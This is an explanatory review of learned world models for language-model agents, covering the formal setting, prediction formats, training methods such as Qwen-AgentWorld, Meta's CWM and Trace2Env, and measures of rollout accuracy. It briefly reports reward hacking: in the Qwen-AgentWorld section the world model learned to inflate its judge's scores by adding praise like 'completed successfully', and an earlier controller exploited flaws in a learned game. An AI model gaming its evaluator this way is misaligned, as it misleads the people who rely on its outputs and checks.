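# Learned world models for language-model agents: testing their reliability, updating them with the agent, and measuring what they contribute

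## What a learned world model is and how a language agent uses it

A learned world model predicts what an environment will show after an agent acts in it. For agents built on language models, the environment is usually software, such as a website, terminal, program or phone app. Developers either train the world model on records of past interactions or prompt an existing language model to make the predictions. Given the interaction so far and an action the agent might take, the model predicts the next screen or what will have changed on it. The agent can then learn something about an action's likely effect without taking it.

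Suppose an agent is booking a flight on a page that shows a non-refundable fare and a "Continue" button. If the customer's account has a payment card on file, clicking the button buys the ticket immediately; otherwise, it opens a form asking for one. The page looks the same either way. *Web Agents with World Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2024) describes repeatedly buying a non-refundable ticket as a typical error of web agents. This could happen if the first click buys the ticket but the page reloads without an obvious confirmation, so the agent clicks again.

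The text and buttons on the page are the agent's observation, and clicking "Continue" is an action. Whether a card is on file, and whether an earlier click already went through, belong to the hidden state: facts that affect what happens next but do not appear in the current observation. The policy is the part of the agent that chooses actions, here a language model that reads the page and the customer's request and writes out a click. If the agent predicts the page after "Continue", treats that prediction as if it were real, and predicts what a further click would do there, it has produced a rollout of two steps. The number of steps is the rollout's horizon. (Researchers also speak of the horizon of a task, which for a flight booking might be fifteen clicks.)

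### The formal setting

The usual mathematical description is a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, gives a version that suits language agents well. At step $t$ the environment is in some state $s_t$, which the agent does not see. The agent receives an observation $o_t$, drawn from $p(o_t \mid s_t)$, and takes an action $a_t$. The environment then moves to a new state drawn from $p(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$. All the agent has to go on is the task $g$ and its history $h_t$, which contains every observation up to $o_t$ and every action taken before it. The policy is therefore a distribution $\pi(a_t \mid h_t, g)$. A good policy is one that collects a high total reward, on average, over the steps of the task.

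A world model is a learned approximation $p_\theta(o_{t+1} \mid h_t, a_t)$ to the true distribution of the next observation, where $\theta$ stands for the model's weights. In the simplest case developers fit it to recorded triples of history, action and next observation, adjusting $\theta$ to make the observations that really followed as probable as possible. The distribution that it tries to match has three ingredients:

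$$p(o_{t+1} \mid h_t, a_t) = \sum_{s_t,\, s_{t+1}} p(o_{t+1} \mid s_{t+1})\; p(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)\; p(s_t \mid h_t).$$

From right to left, these are an estimate of the hidden state given the history, the rule by which the software changes when the agent acts, and the way the software displays its new state. (Zhu's formula also averages over which environment the agent might be in, since an agent on an unfamiliar site has to work that out too.)

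The prediction can be uncertain even if the airline's software is entirely deterministic. If the history leaves a 30% chance that a card is on file, the right prediction for "Continue" is a purchase confirmation with probability 0.3 and a payment form with probability 0.7. A world model that returns only the more likely page will show the agent a harmless form. If the ticket costs 400 euros and has the wrong date on it, the agent won't see an expected loss of 120 euros. Opening the account settings to look for a card would remove the uncertainty, but learning more about how the button works would not.

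To produce a rollout, one samples a predicted observation $\hat{o}_{t+1}$ from the model, appends it and the action to the history, then picks another action and predicts again. Any mistake in $\hat{o}_{t+1}$ therefore becomes part of the input to later predictions. For this reason, *Agentic World Modeling* (Chu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) separates one-step predictors from simulators. In this scheme, a simulator's rollouts must stay usable over many steps, change sensibly when the actions change, and obey the rules of the domain. On a website, those rules include error codes and permission checks, which a model can easily leave out of a page that still looks plausible.

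### A separate model, or knowledge inside the policy

A policy can behave well at the checkout without ever producing a prediction. If its training data contained thousands of bookings, it may have picked up the habit of opening the payment settings first. Its weights then hold some knowledge of what buttons do, but only in the form of a tendency to click one thing and avoid another. Zhu puts the relation in one line:

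$$p(a_t, o_{t+1} \mid h_t, g) = \pi(a_t \mid h_t, g)\; p(o_{t+1} \mid h_t, a_t, g).$$

The left side describes how interactions unfold, and it splits into a policy and a world model. The policy shows which action the agent is likely to take, while the world model can also predict the result of an action the agent would never choose. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a world model from an ordinary language-model reply by this counterfactual role, which is to predict how a given state would change if the agent took a given action.

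A world model counts as separate if one can give it any history and action and get a predicted observation back, so the same language model can act as policy under one prompt and as world model under another. But a model that can operate a website may still be poor at predicting what a click does. Chae and colleagues gave four language models of 2024 a web page and an action, and asked them to choose which of two similar-looking pages would follow. The models averaged 54.75% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%. Current models may do much better.

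### Three uses

Lookahead means predicting the outcomes of several candidate actions before executing one. In the booking example the policy might propose "Continue", "Payment settings" and "Back". The world model predicts what would follow each of them, and an evaluator, which is a model that scores candidate actions, rates the results against the customer's request. The agent executes the action

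$$a_t = \arg\max_{a \in A_t} V(g, h_t, a, \hat{o}^{\,a}_{t+1}),$$

where $A_t$ is the set of candidates, $V$ is the evaluator's score and $\hat{o}^{\,a}_{t+1}$ is the observation predicted for action $a$. It then looks at the page that really appears and starts over. Control engineers know this pattern as model predictive control. The rival method is to try the actions for real and back out of the bad ones, as tree-search agents do in test environments by resetting the site and repeating the earlier clicks. Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Is Your LLM Secretly a World Model of the Internet?*, object that live websites allow no such reset. A single shop has many actions that are hard or impossible to take back, from submitting an order to creating an account.

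A world model can also replace the website while the policy is being trained. The policy acts, the world model predicts the resulting page, and the policy acts again on that page. When the attempt ends, a judge such as a learned reward model or another language model scores it, and reinforcement learning shifts the policy towards attempts that scored well. The policy can make mistakes in simulation, such as buying the wrong ticket, without real consequences. However, errors in the world model are harder to contain than in lookahead. An agent using lookahead sees a real page after every action, which shows it when a prediction was wrong. Simulated training has no real pages to correct the predictions, so the policy learns the world model's errors.

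The remaining use treats prediction purely as a training exercise for the policy. A recorded interaction contains observations as well as actions, and training on the actions alone leaves the observations unused as targets. Developers can add them by minimising a combined loss,

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_t \big[\log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid h_t, g) + \lambda \log p_\theta(o_{t+1} \mid h_t, a_t)\big],$$

with one set of weights for both terms and a number $\lambda$ that sets how much prediction counts. In deployment the agent just acts and need not generate any predicted page. The hope is that weights which can predict what a button does will also choose buttons better. Zhu cites an encouraging case from robotics, a system called Fast-WAM that trains on actions and future video frames together. It chose actions without generating any frames and was still competitive with systems that generate both. How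 much of the benefit comes from training on predictions, and how much from making them at run time, Zhu leaves as an open question.

### From Dyna to web agents

*A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026), by a team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, traces the idea of a world model to Kenneth Craik, who proposed in 1943 that organisms carry working models of their surroundings and try out actions on them. Dyna, a family of learning programs from 1990, applied a similar idea. Sutton's *Integrated Modeling and Control Based on Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Programming* describes a Dyna agent that learns a model of a 6-by-9 maze by observing what each real move does. Between real moves, it practises on hypothetical ones generated by this model. With 100 hypothetical moves for every real one, the agent had generally found the shortest route by its fourth trip, and it improved far more slowly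 without them.

Sutton also changed the maze partway through. When a shortcut opened, only the version of Dyna with a bonus for actions it had not tried in a long time found it. The other versions kept following their old route, because their models did not include the shortcut and they had no bonus for exploring.

In *World Models*, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) took a similar approach with neural networks and video games. One network compressed each frame into a short vector, another predicted the next vector, and a small controller chose the action. For a game about dodging fireballs, they trained the controller entirely on the second network's predictions. It then survived for about 1,100 time steps in the real game, which counts as solved at 750.

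In early attempts, the controller learned to move in ways that stopped the predicted monsters from ever firing, which didn't work in the real game. When the predictions had almost no randomness, the controller scored 2,086 out of a possible 2,100 in the learned game but 193 in the real one, slightly worse than random play at 210. More randomness made the learned game's flaws harder to exploit, and at the best setting the controller scored 918 in the learned game and 1,092 in the real one. Ha and Schmidhuber suggested that harder tasks would need a loop in which the improved controller gathers new data, the world model trains on it, and the controller trains again.

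Researchers began using language models as simulators in 2023. In *Reasoning with Language Model is Planning with World Model*, Hao, Gu and colleagues (2023) prompted one language model both to propose steps and to describe the state after each step. A tree search then spent more simulated steps on the branches that looked promising. On Blocksworld, a puzzle about restacking blocks, the method solved 64% of problems that took two to six moves. Prompting the model to write out its plan step by step solved almost none. It is hard to say how much the predictions contributed to this result, because the experimenters also supplied the list of legal moves and a score for how many goal conditions each predicted state met, and Blocksworld has essentially no hidden state.

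The first web agents with world models appeared in late 2024. Chae and colleagues trained a model to describe in words what an action changes on a page. Gu and colleagues prompted GPT-4o to write such descriptions and also trained a smaller model to do so. Both groups reported better results than from agents that act without lookahead. According to Li and colleagues, the field began to grow rapidly in 2025.

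### The recurring test environments

Many of the experiments since then have used the same few environments.

- Shridhar, Yuan and colleagues (2020), in *ALFWorld*, turned six types of household chore, such as heating an object and putting it in its place, into text games, with separate tests for rooms that did and did not appear in training.
- *ScienceWorld* (2022) sets 30 tasks on 10 topics from elementary-school science, in a text world that simulates heat, circuits, chemistry and biology.
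- Yao, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *WebShop*, built a mock shop with 1.18 million real products and 12,087 written shopping requests.
- WebArena has 812 tasks on simulated websites of five kinds: a shop, a forum, a code-hosting service, a content-management system and a map.
- AndroidWorld runs Android apps on an emulated phone and inspects the state of the device to see whether the agent completed its task.

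Experimenters can reset all of these environments to a known starting point, so they can try two actions from the same state and compare each predicted page with the page that action really produces. A live airline site shows only the result of the action the agent took. However, these environments differ from the cases that motivate the work. In WebShop, every click has a fixed result, there are only four types of page, and pressing "Buy" ends the attempt, so an agent cannot buy the same thing twice.

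Someone deciding whether to give the booking agent a world model would want to know whether the model stays reliable over rollouts of many steps and on sites unlike those in its training data. They would also want to know whether the model can improve along with the agent, which will reach new kinds of page as it gets better, and whether it causes better decisions. The last question is easy to get wrong because an agent with lookahead usually also considers more candidate actions and spends more computation on scoring them. Those differences alone might have stopped the agent from buying second tickets.

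## Choosing what the model predicts and how to train it

The builder of a world model first has to decide what form its predictions should take. Suppose the customer booking the flight has no card on file, so clicking "Continue" opens a payment form. A model could express this prediction in at least six ways.

| Prediction target | What the model outputs for the click |
|---|---|
| Full next page as text | Every element of the new page: the heading "Payment", a "Card number" field, "Total: 400 euros", a "Pay now" button, the menu, the footer |
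| Description of the change | "A form asking for card details replaces the fare summary." |
| Screenshot | An image of the payment page |
| Renderable code | HTML that a browser turns into the payment page |
| Variable values, line by line | `card = None`, then `page = "payment_form"`, as the site's checkout code runs |
| A program that is itself the simulator | `if card is None: page = "payment_form"`, otherwise `page = "confirmation"`; running the program gives the prediction |

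The full page as text usually means the accessibility tree, a list of headings, fields and buttons that browsers produce for screen readers. It keeps the exact wording and everything the agent could click next, so a predicted tree can serve directly as input to the next step of a rollout. It leaves out pictures and most of the layout, and it is long, although most of it repeats the previous page. *MobileDreamer* (Cao, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) uses a shorter version for phone screens, a list of elements, each with a label, its text and the coordinates of its box.

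Chae and colleagues avoided the repetition by predicting only a description of what changes. Li, Kallidromitis and colleagues (2025) give another reason to do this in *MobileWorldBench*. When someone scrolls through a news app, no model can know which headlines will appear, and an agent looking for the "Subscribe" button doesn't need them. A description can just say that more articles load. But it may also leave out something important, such as the wrong travel date on a payment form, and a model predicting the result of a second click has to start from a description instead of an actual page. Writing the descriptions can also introduce errors. In *MobileWorldBench*, language models wrote them from screenshots taken before and after each action, and human checkers found errors in 13.8% of a sample before automatic filtering and 4.7% after it.

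A screenshot keeps the layout, colours and icons, but image generators predict screenshots poorly. *Generative Visual Code Mobile World Models* (Koh, Han et al., 2026) tested two generators on phone screens. Emu3.5 produced a screen consistent with the action in 25.8% of cases and Qwen-Image-Edit in 13.4%, often with illegible text. Emu3.5 still scored 70.5% on visual similarity to the real next screen, about the same as a model whose screens were consistent with the action three times as often. Much of a phone screen stays the same after a tap, so a generator can score well on similarity by redrawing the old screen.

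That better model was gWorld, which Koh and colleagues trained to write the next screen as web code. Code2World (Zheng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) works the same way. Text on the predicted screen is legible because the model writes it as text, and a browser lays out the page. Photographs are lost, and Code2World replaces them with short labels such as "Red Shoe". Some code also fails to render, though training reduced the failure rate from 40.1% for the 8-billion-parameter model that gWorld started from to 1.4%.

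The phone recordings contained only screenshots, so both teams first had to create the target code. For Code2World, GPT-5 translated each screenshot into HTML. If the rendered result did not look enough like the original, GPT-5 received both images and corrected the code. This produced over 80,000 examples. For gWorld, Koh and colleagues used Gemini 3 Flash to make 260,000 examples. They also showed Gemini the real next screen and had it explain why the action led there. gWorld learns to write such an explanation before the code.

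All of these formats describe what the user would see and leave out hidden state, such as whether a card is on file. Variable values include hidden state, but only someone who can run the site's own code can record them.

A simulator program can also include it, as a variable that the program's author has inferred. In WorldCoder, an early system of this kind, a language model writes Python code for how the environment changes. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), the model keeps revising the program until the output is correct. *ProDVI* (2026) summarises a related method that repairs programs using unit tests and recorded trajectories. Li and colleagues point out in their survey of text world models that such programs give exactly reproducible results and that people can inspect them. The main drawback is the effort of writing and repairing them, which *The Landscape of Agentic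 Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) describes as substantial.

The main weakness is that a program can only simulate mechanisms that someone put into it. *VisualPatchWorld* (2026) points out that adjusting a physical simulator's constants cannot add a missing mechanism. For example, if no customer in the recordings had a card on file, the booking program would probably have no branch for an immediate purchase. Writing a complete program seems realistic for a game with published rules, but much less so for an airline's website.

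### From recordings to a trained model

Training is much the same for every target except the simulator program. Developers first collect trajectories, and they have good reason to keep the failed ones, because a policy that is still learning will take wrong actions and the world model has to predict what follows. *CWM* (2025), from Meta's FAIR CodeGen team, describes collecting 3 million trajectories of an agent trying to fix software, without removing those in which the fix failed.

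Next, they put each trajectory into the format of a chat, with the agent's action in the place of the user's message and the environment's response in the place of the assistant's reply. Ordinary fine-tuning then teaches the model to write the response. If $c$ stands for the opening instructions and $o_{t+1,j}$ for the $j$-th token of the next observation, the loss is

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_t m_t \sum_j \log p_\theta\big(o_{t+1,j} \mid c, h_t, a_t, o_{t+1,<j}\big).$$

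The weight $m_t$, between 0 and 1, sets how much each response counts. The history $h_t$ contains real observations throughout, so this training never includes rollouts with the model's own mistakes.

The loss weights all tokens equally, which causes two problems. If a click changes 20 tokens on a page of 1,000, 980 terms of the inner sum concern text the model only has to copy. The loss also penalises harmless differences. In an example from Cao and colleagues, a box has corners at (100, 200) and (300, 400), and the model places them at (101, 199) and (301, 399). The two boxes overlap by 98%, but all four numbers are wrong. Listing the right elements in a different order also raises the loss. To address this, Cao and colleagues add a second loss term that pairs each predicted element with a real one, choosing the pairing with the lowest total mismatch, and penalises only the remaining differences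 in position, label and text. Other methods train on the differences between the outcomes of candidate actions.

Reinforcement learning is an optional last step. The model samples several predictions for the same input, a judge gives each a reward $R_i$, and training makes the better ones more likely. Code2World uses a common version of this, in which each prediction's advantage is

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \operatorname{mean}(R)}{\operatorname{std}(R) + \epsilon},$$

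where the mean and standard deviation run over the samples for that input and $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The reward has two parts, both from a model that judges images. One part compares the rendered prediction with the real next screen. The other asks whether the prediction is a valid consequence of the action, and here the judge does not see the real screen. It could therefore give full marks to a payment form when the real click bought the ticket. The accuracy figures for gWorld and the image generators have the same limitation, since those judges also saw only the old screen, the action and the prediction. They measure whether a screen is plausible, which is easier than getting it right.

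### Qwen-AgentWorld

*Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), by the Qwen team, applies the recipe with one model to seven kinds of environment: websites, Android apps, desktop operating systems, terminals, software repositories, search engines, and tools that agents call through the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting models to other software. The model comes in sizes of 35 billion and 397 billion parameters and takes all screens as text. Its instructions can include the environment's initial state, such as installed packages or free disk space, which narrows what a command can return.

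The team collected more than 10 million trajectories. Some came from agents working in environments on the team's own machines, others from public logs such as terminal recordings, and the rest from the development of earlier Qwen models. Training had three stages:

1. Continued pre-training on trajectories, together with reference texts on subjects such as law and medicine. A model that simulates a hospital's software needs some medical facts.
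2. Fine-tuning on 7,094 trajectories with written reasoning before the prediction. A general model produced three attempts at each example, and a judge kept the best one if it was good enough.
3. Reinforcement learning on 92,308 trajectories, with one prediction from each. When the team took several predictions from the same trajectory, their long shared histories made training collapse.

In the first stage, the team used the weight $m_t$ to reduce the influence of uninformative responses. They compared the words in each action and its response. If a tool mostly repeats its input, the response is treated as an echo and only 5% of its tokens are included in the loss, while the response to a command that returns a file's contents is included in full. For websites, apps and desktops, the team also deleted turns in which nothing changed. Most of these came from slow loading, and keeping them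 would have taught the model to copy the old page. But the filter may also remove clicks that really do nothing, and a model that has rarely seen such clicks may predict that clicking a disabled button will work.

In the third stage, nine-tenths of the reward came from a language-model judge that rated predictions for format, factuality, consistency, realism and quality. The rest came from programs that checked the answer. The world model learned to exploit the judge by adding praise to its predictions, such as saying that an operation had "completed successfully with all fields correctly populated". The program checks helped counter this, as did prompting the judge to require an exact match wherever the correct output was fixed.

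The team had agents work through established benchmarks and recorded 2,170 real responses for the models to predict. A judge compared each prediction with the real response, using the same five criteria. The larger model scored 58.71 out of 100, just ahead of GPT-5.4 at 58.25. Training raised the larger Qwen model's score from 54.74 to 58.71 and the smaller one's from 47.73 to 56.39. Search was the hardest domain, with a best score of 37.82, because a model has no access to the web's current contents.

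Another experiment used reinforcement learning on terminal data alone. Scores rose by 14.2 points on terminals, 11.8 on search and 11.5 on software repositories, with gains appearing in the first ten training steps. The Qwen team concludes that the model learned general knowledge of how environments respond. But the reward and the test use the same five criteria, so a model that had learned to produce what the judge scores highly would also improve in every domain. This is unlikely to explain all of the gains, because the team's program-based checks support its main ranking.

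### Meta's Code World Model

Meta's Code World Model (CWM) has 32 billion parameters and learns from programs whose internal state developers can record. Its training data include traces of more than 120 million Python functions. A trace lists the program's local variables before each line runs. The line is the action, and the variables after it runs are the next observation. One of Meta's examples is a function `f(a, b)` that sets `y` to `a`, adds `y * i` to `y` for each `i` from 0 to `b - 1`, and returns `y`.

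For `f(1, 3)`, the model has to produce the following trace. CWM marks unchanged variables with an ellipsis, and the table leaves them out.

| Next line to run | Variables that are new or changed |
|---|---|
| `y = a` | a = 1, b = 3 |
| `for i in range(b)` | y = 1 |
| `y += y * i` | i = 0 |
| `for i in range(b)` | none |
| `y += y * i` | i = 1 |
| `for i in range(b)` | y = 2 |
| `y += y * i` | i = 2 |
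| `for i in range(b)` | y = 6 |
| `return y` | none |

The function returns 6. The trace is a short rollout, because the model computes each row from the rows it has already written. If it wrote y = 3 instead of y = 2, it would then return 9.

Writing out the intermediate values makes predictions much more accurate. On CruxEval, a test of predicting what short functions return, CWM was right 87.7% of the time with a full trace and 58.1% when it had to give the return value immediately in the same format. With reasoning in ordinary language, it was right 94.3% of the time but used 1,164 tokens on average, compared with 497 for the full trace.

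Meta also trained smaller models on different mixtures of data. Adding traces raised the CruxEval score from 44.6% to 73.9%, but the share of real software bugs the model could fix barely changed, going from 18.6% to 18.4%. Adding the agent trajectories then raised that share to 22.1%. So learning to predict variables in detail did not by itself improve bug fixing. The agent trajectories may have helped because they contain responses from the environment, or just because they show an agent at work.

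The traces also omit global variables and effects outside the program. A line that charges a credit card or deletes a file may leave every local variable unchanged, so the trace would not show the charge or the deletion.

### Trace2Env

Deleted files show why a terminal is hard to simulate. The command `rm report.txt` normally prints nothing. If the agent types `cat report.txt` twenty steps later, the terminal should return an error, but no earlier output shows that the file is gone. The model has to either work this out from the old command each time it makes a prediction or record the deletion when it happens.

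*From Traces to Agentic Worlds* (Long, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents Trace2Env, a system that requires no training. A general language model reads logs of past sessions and compiles them into a "worldbook". This contains the available commands, the kinds of facts worth tracking, rules that recur across the logs, and the original recordings as evidence. For the terminal, 20 recorded sessions were enough. The worldbook then stays fixed, while a separate workspace holds the facts of the current session and a memory of its earlier steps.

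When the agent acts, a language model looks up what it needs in the worldbook and the workspace, then proposes the next observation and a list of state changes, such as "report.txt no longer exists". Ordinary code tests these changes on a copy of the state and saves them if they break no rules. Keeping the worldbook separate from the workspace prevents facts from leaking between sessions. For example, the model can use an old log to learn how `cat` displays a file, but not to establish that the file still exists. If the workspace does not list a file, Trace2Env treats its existence as unknown.

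In one test case, the agent ran `pip install pandas`, which installs the pandas Python library and any other packages it needs. A model with only the standard prompt predicted that only pandas would be installed. Trace2Env correctly predicted that pandas and two packages it requires would be installed, and it gave the right versions of all three. Its record of the packages from an earlier installation did not include those two, and the worldbook contained a session in which they were installed with pandas.

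On the terminal part of the Qwen team's benchmark, Trace2Env raised GPT-5.6's score from 55.76 to 64.89. Most of the gain came from the worldbook and from letting the model look things up. Removing the tracked state lowered the score by only 0.97 points, with a standard error of 0.78, so the effect could be zero. A small effect is plausible because the benchmark supplies the full real history before every prediction, and a strong model can often reconstruct the state from that.

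The model has no such help in a rollout. Long and colleagues had an agent carry out household chores in simulated versions of ALFWorld, then replayed its actions in the real game. Only 3% of the replays succeeded when the simulator was a model with the standard prompt, compared with 85% when it was Trace2Env. In one episode, the agent typed `put tissuebox 2 on coffeetable 1`, a command the game does not accept. The prompted model reported success, so the agent continued as if the box were on the table. Trace2Env reported that nothing had happened and that the agent was still holding the box. The agent asked for help, found that the right command was `move`, and finished the task. Success here depended on both tracking the state and knowing which commands the game accepts, and the experiment did not separate the two. If the prompted model accepted `put` in most episodes, that one mistake could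 explain much of the difference.

### Prompting a large model or fine-tuning a small one

Trace2Env gives a general model better information without changing the model itself. The alternative is to fine-tune a smaller model, which several comparisons seem to favour strongly. The 8-billion-parameter gWorld produced a plausible next screen in 74.9% of cases, compared with 55.7% for the 402-billion-parameter Llama 4 without special training. Cao and colleagues scored how well predicted screen elements matched the real ones, from 0 to 1. Their fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter model scored 0.76, and the best of four prompted general models scored 0.41.

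Part of this advantage comes from learning the output format. The model that gWorld started from produced a plausible screen in 29.2% of cases, but 40.1% of its code did not render. Among the screens that did render, about 49% were plausible, compared with about 76% for gWorld. So the training improved the predictions themselves, but by less than the overall figures suggest. The prompted models in Cao and colleagues' test were at a similar disadvantage because they had to match lists of elements made by a particular text-recognition program. One of them found fewer than 10% of the elements, perhaps because it listed only the important ones.

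General models also improve quickly. In Long and colleagues' tests, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored 60.65 on the Qwen team's terminal tasks with only the standard prompt, while the larger Qwen-AgentWorld, a specialised model, scored 57.73. Qwen-AgentWorld still did better on software repositories, scoring 68.49 to DeepSeek's 63.50. If a builder fine-tunes a model today, next year's general model may match it without fine-tuning.

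The choice between a prompted model and a fine-tuned one may therefore depend on how many predictions are needed. On web pages, Trace2Env with GPT-5.6 costs about $0.39 per prediction. Comparing three actions at each of fifteen clicks would add almost $18 to the cost of booking a flight. That might be acceptable if the agent compared actions only before clicks that could spend money. Training a policy on 10,000 simulated bookings of fifteen clicks each would take 150,000 predictions and cost nearly $60,000. At that scale, a small model on the builder's own hardware becomes attractive. It makes sense to start with a prompted model and a few dozen recorded sessions, including failed ones, and to fine-tune only if the predictions cost too much or the model keeps making mistakes that better information doesn't fix.

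## Measuring accuracy from one step to a long rollout

How many mistakes a world model can afford depends on how far ahead it has to predict. An error rate that is acceptable for checking one click can ruin a simulated booking of fifteen. Builders can measure this with three tests:

1. Give the model a real history and an action, and compare its prediction with the observation that really followed.
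2. Start from a real observation and let the model produce a rollout. The actions can come from a recording, or from an agent that acts on the predicted pages.
3. Take the actions an agent chose inside the world model, carry them out in the real environment, and count how often the task succeeds.

One-step scoring is easy to do at scale because logs of past sessions contain thousands of test cases. But each case starts from a real history, so the score doesn't measure how the model behaves after its own mistakes. Measuring that takes a rollout, in which the model continues from its own predictions. Replaying the rollout's actions in the real environment then shows whether the mistakes mattered, though the experimenter must be able to reset that environment.

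### Scoring a single step

The simplest score is exact match, the share of predictions that are identical to the real observation. A model that writes "€400" where the page has "400 euros" gets no credit. F1 over words gives partial credit for the words that the prediction and the observation share, but a model can score well on it by copying the previous page.

F1 on changed facts removes the reward for copying. Let $D$ be the set of facts that really changed, with their new values, and $\hat{D}$ the set the model predicted. Then

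$$F_1 = \frac{2\,|D \cap \hat{D}|}{|D| + |\hat{D}|}.$$

Suppose clicking "Continue" changes three facts: the page becomes a confirmation, the booking becomes paid, and the card is charged 400 euros. A model that predicts only the first two changes scores $2 \times 2 / (3 + 2) = 0.8$, and one that repeats the old page scores 0. *EvoBelief* (2026) uses this measure and gives a score of 1 when the model correctly predicts that nothing changes. On 1,500 ScienceWorld steps, one prompted model scored 0.60 on exact match, 0.73 on changed facts and 0.79 on F1 over words, so the choice of measure can matter as much as the choice of model. If half of the actions in a test do nothing, a model that always predicts "no change" will score 0.5, so scores on actions that have effects are worth reporting separately.

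Exact match also doesn't distinguish small errors from large ones. *Grid-Bench* (Xu, Song and colleagues, 2026) gave language models a grid of about 250 cells and a list of operations, such as reflecting a region or moving objects until they hit an obstacle, and asked for the final grid. After eight operations, Kimi K2.5 and MiniMax M2.5 had similar exact-match scores. But on the 84 grids that both got wrong, Kimi's median error was 14 cells and MiniMax's was 67.

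Multiple-choice tests are much easier. In *R-WoM* (2025), models picked the true next observation from two similar candidates more than 75% of the time. But a rollout requires the model to write the next page, and a model that can recognise the right page may not be able to write it.

The number of test cases matters too. If a model makes no errors on 300 independent steps, the builder can only rule out error rates above about 1%, at the usual 95% confidence level. An error rate of 1% per step would still make at least one error likely over a long rollout.

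### The arithmetic of compounding

If each step is right with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance of no error in $H$ steps is $p^H$. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn this around to get the number of steps at which the chance falls to some level $s$:

$$H_s = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}.$$

| Accuracy per step | No error in 15 steps | No error in 50 steps | Steps until the chance falls below 50% |
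|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 46% | 8% | 14 |
| 99% | 86% | 61% | 69 |
| 99.9% | 99% | 95% | 693 |

Raising a world model's one-step accuracy from 99% to 99.9% is a gain of only 0.9 percentage points, but it means rollouts can run ten times as long before the first mistake. This calculation assumes that accuracy stays constant and that the model never recovers from a mistake.

A more general result needs neither assumption, and it covers models that predict probabilities. It measures the error of a prediction by total variation, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any event:

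$$\mathrm{TV}(p, q) = \tfrac{1}{2} \sum_o |p(o) - q(o)|.$$

Suppose the true probabilities of a purchase confirmation and a payment form are 0.3 and 0.7, and the model gives 0.2 and 0.8. The total variation is 0.1. The two distributions overlap on the remaining 0.9, which is the sum of the smaller probability for each page, $0.2 + 0.7$.

Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, follow this overlap through a rollout. Suppose that the policy is fixed and that no prediction is off by more than $\varepsilon$. After one step, the real and simulated distributions overlap by at least $1 - \varepsilon$. From the part they share, the next step again preserves at least a fraction $1 - \varepsilon$, and so on, so after $H$ steps the overlap is at least $(1-\varepsilon)^H$. If success depends only on what happened in those steps, it follows that

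$$|P_{\text{real}}(\text{success}) - P_{\text{model}}(\text{success})| \le 1 - (1-\varepsilon)^H \le H\varepsilon.$$

With $\varepsilon = 1\%$ and 50 steps, the success rate inside the model can be off by at most 39.5 percentage points, or 50 by the simpler bound $H\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon = 5\%$, the simpler bound is 250 points, which is uninformative because a success rate can't be off by more than 100.

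In this form, $\varepsilon$ has to cover the worst prediction at any history the policy might reach, which nobody can measure. *When to Trust Your Model* (2019) gives a more usable version, in which the same $H\varepsilon$ limit holds when $\varepsilon$ is the average error at each step over the situations the policy actually visits. In a deterministic environment, the total variation is the probability that the model predicts the wrong observation. A one-step test therefore guarantees a limit on the error of a whole rollout, but only if the test histories come from the same agent that will act in the rollout, not from an earlier version of it.

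### Why real rollouts do better or worse

Many errors are harmless. A simulated shop can get a product description wrong without affecting the checkout, and a wrong total can disappear when the next page recalculates it. In Grid-Bench, GPT-5.6 Sol gave the exact final grid 95% of the time after one operation and 13% after 64. If each operation had an independent 95% chance of being correct, accuracy after 64 would have been about 4%. Later operations can overwrite a wrong cell, which may explain part of the difference. The model gave each answer in a single response, so this was not a rollout.

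Another likely reason is that some tasks are easier than others. If a model is always right on half of its tasks and right 90% of the time per step on the other half, its average step accuracy is 95%, but half of its rollouts are still perfect after 64 steps. Grid-Bench mixes easy and hard operations. In the longer tests, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 79 of 96 grids that involved relabelling a region, but only 17 of 96 that involved growing or eroding one.

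Simulator programs are an extreme case of errors that are not independent, because a correct rule is correct every time. Schwoebel, Semenec and colleagues (2026), in *World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models*, had language models write programs for three small worlds with known rules, such as a software team's backlog. The programs reproduced all 24 rollouts of twenty steps exactly, while a language model predicting step by step completed none. This was a small test with small models, by a team whose company publishes the tool. The result also depended on the model writing the programs. Every program written by a weak model passed the automatic checks, which only test whether a program runs and respects certain constraints, but none was right in all cases.

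Rollouts are less accurate than compounding the one-step error would suggest if the first error takes the model to a state unlike its training data. *Self-Correcting Models for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Talvitie, 2016) gives an example from a simple shooting game with three targets, whose bullseyes move from side to side. The model's only input is the current image, which doesn't show which way a bullseye is moving, but the model can predict everything else perfectly. A model trained for the lowest one-step error draws a bullseye in the wrong place. The resulting image is unlike anything in its training data, so its next prediction is worse, and within a few steps whole targets disappear. Another model makes the same errors on real images, so it gets the same one-step score, but it still predicts sensibly from incorrect images and its targets don't disappear.

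Language models have a related weakness: they make more errors when their earlier errors are in their input. Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of words with numbers attached and asked for a running total as words came in. They then planted wrong totals in the history. The more wrong totals it contained, the less accurate the models were at turn 100, even the largest models that answered without reasoning first. Prompting models to write out their reasoning first did not remove the effect, but Qwen3 models that had learned to reason through reinforcement learning were unaffected. Keeping a running total is a different task from predicting a website, but in a rollout the model's earlier outputs are also in its input. It may therefore help to build a world model on a language model that has learned to reason through reinforcement learning.

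Talvitie's remedy is to train the model on its own flawed outputs, with the real next state as the target. This works only if the environment is close to deterministic. Suppose a model correctly gives a 30% chance that "Continue" buys the ticket. One simulated click and one real click will disagree 42% of the time ($2 \times 0.3 \times 0.7$), and every page after that will look wrong even though the model is perfect. The same problem affects any test that compares a sampled rollout with a recording page by page. When the outcome depends on chance or hidden state, it is fairer to compare success rates over many rollouts.

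### Replaying the actions for real

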